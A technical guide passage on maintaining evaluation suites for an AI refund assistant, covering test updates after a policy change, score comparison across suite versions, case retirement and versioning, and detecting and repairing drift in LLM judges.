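So far, the correct answers have stayed the same while the prompt changed. Now suppose the shop cuts its refund window from 60 days to 30. A customer who asks about returning headphones bought 45 days ago should now be told "no" instead of "yes", but the old tests would mark that answer as wrong.

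| Part of the suite | What to do |
|---|---|
| Policy page used in tests | Replace it, and remove the old page so the assistant can't find it |
| Customers' messages | Keep them, and add purchases made 30 and 31 days ago |
| Reference answers | Change "yes" to "no" for purchases 31 to 60 days old, and correct any answer that states the window |
| Expert labels | Regrade old replies about those purchases, and any reply that states the window |
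| Rubric text | Replace "60 days", or refer to the current policy instead of a number |
| Examples in the judge's prompt | Rewrite any whose critique or verdict depends on 60 days |
| Code checks | Change the date limit and any search for "60 days" |
| Checks of identity, the 15% fee, tone and format | Keep them |

Searching the suite for "60" will find only some of these, because a reply may say "two months" or approve a 45-day-old purchase without mentioning the window. It helps to label each case with the requirement it tests, as one practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues did.

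The golden set takes the most care because its labels change in both directions. A reply that approved the 45-day-old purchase now fails, and one that refused it may now pass. A reply about a 10-day-old purchase also fails if it adds "you have 60 days". If the expert labeled policy and tone separately, only the policy labels need another look, but if the expert gave one overall verdict, somebody has to reread the whole reply. The team then has to measure the judge's error rates again on the new labels.

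An outdated example in the judge's prompt is easy to miss. If the rubric sets a 30-day refund limit but a worked example marks a refund on day 45 as correct, the judge gets contradictory instructions and may follow either. If the rubric instead refers to a policy supplied with each case, teams have fewer places to update, but they still need to check the examples.

The shop also has to decide which terms apply to customers who bought their headphones before the change. If they keep the old terms, the correct answer depends on the purchase date as well as the number of days since, so each test needs an exact purchase date and a fixed "today". Otherwise, a case with a purchase "45 days ago" would eventually fall under the new policy, and its stored answer would become wrong.

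A team can save time by storing the updated assistant's replies as the new reference answers, but a person who knows the refund policy should confirm every changed answer. Otherwise, if the assistant still approves refunds on day 45, the suite will count that mistake as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) found this problem in ordinary software. When models wrote tests for faulty code changes, the tests treated 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults as required behaviour.

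### Scores before and after the change

Suppose the suite has 100 cases, 20 of them about purchases 31 to 60 days old. The old assistant passed 18 of these 20 and 72 of the other 80. Its approvals in the 20 cases now count as failures. Suppose also that the two it failed still fail and that none of its replies in the other 80 mentions the window.

| | Old suite, 100 cases | Updated suite, 100 cases | The 80 unaffected cases |
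|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 90 | 72 | 72 |
| New assistant | Not run | 88 | 70 |

The old assistant's 90 and the new assistant's 88 come from different tests, so they don't show that the new assistant is slightly worse. Rerunning the old assistant gives a fair comparison on the new policy, 72 against 88. The 16-point gain is weak evidence of a general improvement, though, because the old assistant's prompt didn't include the new policy. On the cases the policy change didn't affect, the new assistant passes two fewer. That could easily be chance, but the team should read the cases that the old assistant passed and the new one fails.

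Inspect Evals, a library of more than 200 AI tests from the UK AI Security Institute, regularly has to compare scores from different versions of a test. Its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* suggests running either the old system on the new version of the test or the new system on the old version. In an illustrative example, GPT-4o scores 0.909 on a test and GPT-5 scores 0.955 on a later version with a longer time limit. GPT-4o scores 0.920 when rerun on the later version, so the longer time limit may explain part of the original gap.

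For the refund change, only the first remedy works on the whole suite, because an assistant that follows the 30-day rule should fail the old 45-day case. Either remedy works on the 80 unaffected cases. Rerunning the old assistant also requires its prompt, model and documents, so it may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

The two versions of Commey's paper show how much a scoring rule can matter. The first version accepted JSON surrounded by other text, and Llama 3 with the original prompts passed all 20 extraction cases. The current version normally requires the whole reply to be JSON, and Llama 3 with the original prompts passed none of 30, although the larger suite starts with the same hand-written cases. The "improved" prompt lowered the pass rate from 100% to 90% under the first rule but raised it from 0% to 93% under the current one.

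Husain and Shankar recommend tracking progress over years with product measures, such as the number of active users or the share of customers who leave. These measures keep the same meaning when the suite changes, though prices and competitors also affect them.

### Turning live failures into cases

Teams also add cases from live use, including failures they find by sampling traffic. Anthropic suggests looking through the bug tracker and support queue, and starting with the failures that affect users most. Suppose the assistant approves a refund on day 31 because it counted from the delivery date instead of the purchase date. The team could turn this into a test as follows:

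1. Save the customer's message with the order details and policy the assistant saw, and remove personal information.
2. Ask the refund expert for the correct outcome and a reply that achieves it.
3. Check that the current assistant fails the case and that the expert's reply passes.
4. Add a similar case with the opposite outcome, such as a purchase on day 29.
5. Fix the assistant and keep both cases.

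The third step catches broken tests. Anthropic warns that if no system passes a case after many attempts, the test is more likely to be faulty than the case is to be too hard for the model. It also recommends using cases that two experts would independently grade the same way.

The fourth step prevents the assistant from learning to refuse everyone. Similarly, when Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that needed a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. Tests that rewarded only searching might have produced an assistant that searched for almost everything.

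The video-editing company Descript tests its agent on real users' projects, which it can replay whenever the model changes. According to Zhu and Arasanipalai's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026), each test takes less than six hours and covers quality, cost, speed and errors. Descript uses signs of user dissatisfaction to guide further development. It keeps its regression suite separate from the suite it uses to measure quality.

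### Removing duplicates and retiring tests

A suite that grows from complaints will collect many versions of the same problem. If ten of 50 cases are rewordings of one question, a single fault can fail all ten, and fixing it looks like ten independent improvements. Kotawala measured the effect of related questions on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking, 4 were too small for the test to detect reliably, and this rose to 6 after allowing for the similarity of questions within each subject.

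Software can group cases by similar wording, but a person should decide which to delete. "How do I return a damaged item?" and "How do I return an item I changed my mind about?" look alike, but a shop may have different policies for them. Under a 30-day return policy, cases for day 30 and day 31 differ by one digit and have opposite answers. Merging two cases seems safe when the same rule gives both the same answer and they have passed and failed together in earlier versions. If customers often ask the merged question, the team can record that and give the case more weight.

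Anthropic and Husain differ somewhat on tests that always pass. Anthropic "graduates" them to the regression suite, while Husain considers them less useful and recommends making them harder, running them less often or retiring them. His illustrative schedules show that the difference is mainly about cost:

| Check | Current result | Cost of a failure | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive judge of answer quality | All pass | Medium | Every two weeks, or retire |
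| Code that checks whether a contact was saved | All pass | Medium | After every change |
| Judge of whether an agent follows a new refund policy | None pass | Medium | As often as possible |
| Expensive judge of whether a legal assistant leaks secrets | All pass | High | Before every release |

Harder tests can also reveal progress that easier ones miss. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review company, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because Qodo's tests used short, single-step tasks. Qodo then built tests with longer tasks, which showed the improvement more clearly.

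Noisy and outdated tests need different treatment, as tianpan.co's *Deleting an Eval Case Is a Decision, Not Cleanup* (2026) points out. If a case about identity checks passes and fails at random, the team should repair it, because the shop still needs identity checks. The team can retire the case that checks for refund approval on day 45 once no customer has the old terms. The essay suggests marking such a case as retired, with a reason and a date, instead of deleting it, so that anyone who later wonders why nothing tests day 45 can find the answer.

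### Recording versions and owners

Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each test a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, such as a change to the cases, prompts or scoring rules, or a bug fix that alters results. The letter changes when people have to run the test differently, for example after someone renames a setting. Each new version gets an entry in a changelog. A small team may only need the number and the changelog.

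To reproduce a score, a team needs the versions of the suite, prompt, model and document collection, and of the judge's model and prompt, because changing the judge can also change the score. Husain keeps prompts in Git so that colleagues review them and release them with the software. Commey suggests storing a hash of the prompts and cases to check whether two runs used the same ones. Tools such as Langfuse can automate some of this. Langfuse can pin the test data to its version at a particular time, post the results beside a proposed code change and fail the check if it finds a regression.

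Some changes should trigger a run even though they don't involve code. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the regression suite after a change of model, prompt or search ranking, and after major updates to the documents. The shop's new refund page would therefore call for a run.

Anthropic tried several ways of dividing the work and found it most effective to have a dedicated team maintain the shared testing software while subject experts and product teams wrote most of the cases and ran them. It also encourages salespeople and customer-support managers to contribute cases using a coding agent. At the shop, the person responsible for refund policy should approve changes to the expected answers, so that a developer whose new prompt fails the day-31 case can't make it pass just by editing the answer.

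## Finding and repairing a judge that has drifted

Suppose the refund assistant's pass rate on live conversations falls from 87% to 81% in a month. The assistant may have got worse, the judge may have changed, or customers may be asking harder questions.

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline | A new prompt makes the assistant forget the 15% fee | Run the old and new pipelines on the same messages and grade both with the same judge |
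| The judge | The provider updates its model, or a colleague edits its prompt | Have the judge re-score stored replies that the expert has already graded |
| The cases | A sale brings in questions about discounted items | Compare pass rates within each type of question, and have the expert grade some recent replies |

A change in the mix of cases could explain the whole fall in the pass rate. If the assistant passes 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and the share of hard questions rises from 10% to 30%, its overall pass rate drops from 87% to 81%.

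A judge drifts when its agreement with the human standard declines over time. This can happen because someone changes the judge's model or prompt, or because an unchanged judge is given cases it grades badly. For example, a judge calibrated before a sale might reject correct replies about discounted items.

Scoring code can also change the scores, as it did in Wahi's tests for *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. When pairs of judges debated two answers, the software counted any unreadable opening verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't log how often this happened.

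### How far a new model moves the scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and in every pair the two versions' average scores differed by more than chance could explain.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
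| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A team that tracked only the correlation between the judge and human graders could have missed these shifts. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although the strictest scored the essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient.

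Newer judges are not always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this on proposals for machine-learning research. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific reasons for each one. On code reviews, the same model could still distinguish good work from bad.

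Zhang and Yang match each kind of change to a remedy:

| What the new judge does | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Shifts scores up or down but keeps roughly the same order | Adjust the scores, using outputs that people have graded |
| Reorders the outputs by more than repeated runs of one judge would | Re-score everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Gives most outputs the same score | Don't use it |

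Adjusting a judge's scores corrects the average but does much less to correct individual scores. Sunkavalli simulated a team that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and adjusted both judges using 100 essays with human scores. The adjustment reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing. But across all the judges, the typical error on a single essay fell only from 191 points to 160. At a pass mark of 600, one judge still misclassified 26% of the essays after adjustment.

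### Anchors, and a test that can run all the time

A team that knows when its judge changed can compare the two versions directly. But a provider may update a hosted model without notice, and then the first sign may be a falling score. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to find out whether the judge is responsible:

1. A cheap judge scores every output, and a stronger judge scores a random 30% of them. The strong judge's scores correct the cheap judge's, as in prediction-powered inference.
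2. A "system" test uses these scores to watch for falls in quality, separately for each topic and criterion.
3. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 outputs with human labels. These are the anchors.
4. After every five new outputs, the current strong judge re-scores one anchor chosen at random.
5. An anchor test watches the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels.

The anchors and their labels stay the same, so a lasting shift in the gap means that the judge has changed.

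Both tests must remain reliable when results are checked constantly. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if the team runs it once, but a dashboard that repeats it after every new score creates many more chances for a false alarm. When Li repeated a standard test on the anchor scores this way, it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

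Li's tests work like a series of bets instead. The team starts with an imaginary £1 and, on each anchor, bets part of its money that the judge has changed. If the judge is unchanged, the bets are fair and the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches £100 is at most 1 in 100, however many bets the team makes and however often it checks the total. If the judge has changed, the team tends to win its bets and the money multiplies.

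For one criterion, let y be the judge's score on an anchor and h the human label, both between 0 and 1. The gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

Let q be the average of g over all the anchors with the original judge. If the team bets that the judge has become stricter, its money after n anchors is

W = [1 + λ₁(q − g₁)] × [1 + λ₂(q − g₂)] × … × [1 + λₙ(q − gₙ)]

Here λ is the size of each bet. The team must choose it before seeing the new score and keep it small enough that the money can't fall below zero. A separate series of bets uses g − q to detect whether the judge has become more lenient. With R criteria there are 2R series, and the alarm sounds when the money in any of them reaches £2R/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of ever having a false alarm. For five criteria and an α of 0.1, the threshold is £100.

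Suppose q is 0.55 and a stricter judge starts scoring the anchors 0.15 lower, so g falls to 0.475. With λ at 2, each bet multiplies the money by 1 + 2 × 0.075 = 1.15. If every anchor gave this result, the money would pass £100 after 33 anchors, or 165 new outputs. Real scores vary between anchors, so detection usually takes longer.

A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, so it may trigger the system alarm before the anchor alarm. Li therefore has the team wait for a fixed number of outputs after a system alarm. If the anchor alarm also sounds during the wait, the team attributes the change to the judge. The assistant may have got worse too, but the team can't tell until it has dealt with the judge. If the anchor alarm doesn't sound, the team attributes the change to the system.

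In this method, "system" covers both the pipeline and the cases, so ruling out the judge doesn't show whether a new prompt or harder questions caused the fall. The team still has to make the other two checks in the first table.

### Results on simulated streams

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies that people had rated on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. There were four conditions, each with 60 random streams. In the system condition, helpfulness fell on creative tasks only. In the judge condition, the strong judge's scores dropped by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with some added noise. These are the results with a wait of 50 items:

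| What really changed | No alarm | Attributed to the system | Attributed to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| System | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| Judge | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The median delay in detecting the judge change was 120 items, but this required many anchors. With only 50 anchors, and one re-scored every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 98 of the 120 streams where the judge had changed, because the system alarm went off too long before the anchor alarm.

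The method was also much better at detecting a change in the judge than a decline in the product. It missed 17 of the 60 product declines in the table, and almost all declines on verbosity, complexity or mathematics questions. A team that gets no alarm therefore can't conclude that its product is still as good as it was.

Li also tested two real changes to the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. These were replacing it with Gemini 3.5 Flash and giving the original model a stricter prompt, which included the rule "when torn between two adjacent scores always choose the lower". Li repeated both tests on a second dataset, which contained summaries. Each row below covers 60 streams, and the stricter-prompt rows use a wait of 300 items.

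| Change | Outputs | Shift in average scores, by quality | Attributed to the judge | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Replies | −0.01 to +0.07 | 60 | 498 items |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Summaries | +0.03 to +0.07 | 50 | 555 items |
| Stricter prompt | Replies | −0.15 to +0.03 | 57 | 370 items |
| Stricter prompt | Summaries | −0.23 to −0.10 | 60 | 205 items |

Flash's average scores shifted only slightly from Pro's, but individual scores changed more. The two models gave different scores to 18% to 37% of the replies, depending on the quality being scored. With the smaller set of 50 anchors, the method detected the switch in only 4 of 60 streams.

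The method never attributed the switch to the system, but that is weak evidence for the anchors, because Flash was generally more lenient and the system test checks only for falls in scores. The stricter prompt was a harder test. With a wait of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed 29 of 120 changes on the replies to the system, counting the streams where the system got worse as well. With a wait of 300, it wrongly attributed 10. The longer wait takes less than an hour for a shop with 10,000 conversations a day, but a day and a half for one with 200.

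This monitoring costs about 64% as much as running the strong judge on every output. A version that costs 21% as much missed most system declines. Li also pools the anchors across topics, so a change in the judge that affected only questions about discounted items would be harder to detect.

### Recalibrating as the cases change

Fixed anchors can't reveal that an unchanged judge is failing on a new kind of question, because they contain no questions of that kind. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this situation. It keeps the judge's model and repeatedly rewrites its prompt as new human labels arrive.

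**When to recalibrate.** On the periodic schedule, the system recalibrates after 20 labelled items and then at growing intervals (items 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417). On the error-triggered schedule, it recalibrates when the judge's error over the last 20 or 50 labelled items reaches a limit.

By default, the system learns from the labels collected since the last recalibration and tests new prompts on the previous batch.

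**How to rewrite the prompt.** Kleinkop and colleagues tried five methods, alone and in combination:

| Method | How it changes the prompt |
|---|---|
| GEPA | A model studies the judge's results and rewrites the instructions, keeping several versions that do well on different cases |
| SIMBA | Adds rules or worked examples drawn from earlier results |
| Rubric Synthesis | A stronger model writes 12 scoring rubrics, half of them from scratch, and the best replaces the current one if it scores higher |
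| Simulated annealing | Adds, removes or swaps one worked example at a time, sometimes accepting a worse set so that it doesn't get stuck |
| Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) | Uses the results of earlier trials to predict which sets of examples will work |

The team, which included staff from the retailer Otto Group, used 600 shopping conversations in German and English. People had rated the chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the judge had to predict the average of the three ratings. Each test stream had 500 conversation turns. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download.

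In streams without a deliberate shift, the best method depended on the judge. SIMBA followed by Rubric Synthesis gave GPT-5.4-nano its lowest average error, about 0.48 points. For Gemma, a medium-sized version of SIMBA alone reached 0.50 with 18.7 million tokens, and a larger version used 26.3 million and did no better. With either judge, no other option was more accurate than Rubric Synthesis while also using fewer tokens. Rubric Synthesis was the only single method for which this was true.

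Kleinkop and colleagues then abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214 and compared the recalibrated judges with a judge that kept its starting prompt. The table gives the median reduction in error relative to that judge for one of their three types of stream. A negative figure means recalibration increased the error.

| Judge and method | Before the shift | Just after | After the next recalibration | At the end |
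|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis | 55% | −78% | −106% | 36% |
| GPT, GEPA | 46% | −9% | −10% | 27% |
| GPT, GEPA then TPE | 57% | 14% | 24% | 19% |
| Gemma, Rubric Synthesis (large) | 51% | −22% | −20% | 42% |
| Gemma, SIMBA (medium) | 53% | 29% | 47% | 52% |

With Rubric Synthesis, the GPT judge's error rose from 0.36 points before the shift to 1.10 just after it, then to 1.33 after the next recalibration. Over the whole stream, it did slightly worse than the judge that kept its starting prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the rubrics had become too specialised to the earlier conversations, though they didn't test this.

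The choice of feedback probably delayed the recovery. At turn 265, the system learned from turns 164 to 265, half of which came before the shift. It then tested the new prompts on turns 96 to 163, all of which came before the shift. A prompt suited to the new conversations could easily have scored worse on those turns than one suited to the old conversations. A team that suspects a shift should therefore hold out some of its most recent labels for testing new prompts.

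The comparison with the starting prompt also overstates the benefit of recalibration. That prompt covered only bias, while the labels averaged bias, toxicity and personalisation. Some of the improvement probably came from learning what the labels measured, which the team could have written into the prompt at the start.

### Does reacting to errors work better?

Kleinkop and colleagues tested the error-triggered schedule with two methods, using the GPT judge and another type of stream. The most sensitive setting, which used the last 20 labels and a limit of 0.4 points, did best. With Rubric Synthesis, its average error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the periodic schedule. The least sensitive setting, which used 50 labels and a limit of 0.6, had an error of 0.56.

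For GEPA, the error fell from 0.59 to 0.49, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.55 for what appears to be the same periodic test, so the gain may be smaller. The judges' average error was above the 0.4 limit for much of the stream, so the sensitive setting recalibrated often. Its advantage may come from the extra recalibrations rather than from good timing.

All these results assume that a correct human rating arrives immediately after every turn. If only 2% of customers rated the refund assistant's replies, it would take about 1,000 conversations to fill a window of 20 ratings. Those customers might also be unusually angry, or click thumbs-down because they dislike the policy.

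### Learning from incomplete feedback

In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) recalibrated a judge at Meta using noisier feedback. The judge reviews code changes written by an AI agent, and the labels record whether engineers merged or abandoned each change. Engineers abandon some good changes, for instance because a colleague has already done the same work. A "teacher" model therefore reads the judge's input and the outcome, and drops any label it can't explain from that material.

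To test the teacher, Shahidi and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels. The teacher reduced the share of wrong labels only from 25% to 20%. It was especially poor at spotting bad changes labelled as good, and kept 19 of 22. A shop that learned from complaints would similarly miss refunds that are too generous, since customers rarely complain about them.

The recalibrated judge did better on current work but worse on older work:

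| Code changes the judge hadn't seen | Old judge | Recalibrated judge |
|---|---|---|
| 17 from the agent's current workflow | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 16 from older workflows | 0.50 | −0.02 |

The measure, Scott's pi, corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does. The 95% confidence interval for the gain on current work is wide, from 0.00 to 0.74, because there were so few changes. Most of the gain came from approving more of the good changes. In a larger set of 43 changes, some of which had been used to select the prompt, the new judge approved 18 of the 20 merged changes, up from 12. It rejected only 12 of the 23 abandoned ones, up from 11.

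A team should therefore test a recalibrated judge on both old and new cases. If the old kinds of case still occur, the team may need to keep some of them in the calibration data.

The teacher's refusals can also show when rewriting the prompt won't help. In another experiment, the judge couldn't see the tests that showed whether a code change worked. The teacher refused to explain 12 of 13 failures because the code looked correct, and engineers shown the same material missed nearly all the failures they were given. Similarly, a team whose refund judge can't see the purchase date has to add the date to the judge's input.

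### Pinning, re-scoring and relabelling

A team can prevent most surprise changes by pinning the judge, which means requesting a dated model version instead of a name that always points to the latest one. But pinning works only while the provider offers that version. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but previews may get as little as two weeks. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard judge, shuts down on 14 January 2027, and the GPT-5.4-nano judge from the PromptOps tests follows on 1 April. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay study. A team that needs the same judge for years could run a downloadable model on its own machines.

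The team should run the old and new judges on the same anchors before switching, while both are still available. With a pass/fail judge, it can then compare their TPR and TNR. In Sunkavalli's study, re-scoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. If the new judge is acceptable, the team can use it to re-score some older outputs, making scores from before and after the switch comparable.

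The anchors should include ordinary outputs as well as very good and very bad ones. On Zhang and Yang's anchors, Gemma 4 appeared clearly stricter than Gemma 3, but on a broader set of proposals the difference was about a third as large and could have been due to chance. Like other held-out labels, the anchors shouldn't be used to tune the judge's prompt. The expert also needs to grade a few random live outputs regularly to detect whether the judge is failing on new kinds of cases.

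Sometimes the standard changes. If the shop shortens its refund window and updates the judge but not the anchors, a judge that applies the new policy correctly will seem to have drifted. If it updates neither, the judge's agreement with the anchors won't change, although both are out of date. The expert's standard can also change through criteria drift, so it's worth having the expert regrade a few anchors now and then.

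When the standard has changed, the expert should relabel the affected anchors, as with the golden set. A team that uses Li's method also has to recalculate q and restart the bets at £1, because the old baseline was measured against labels that no longer apply.
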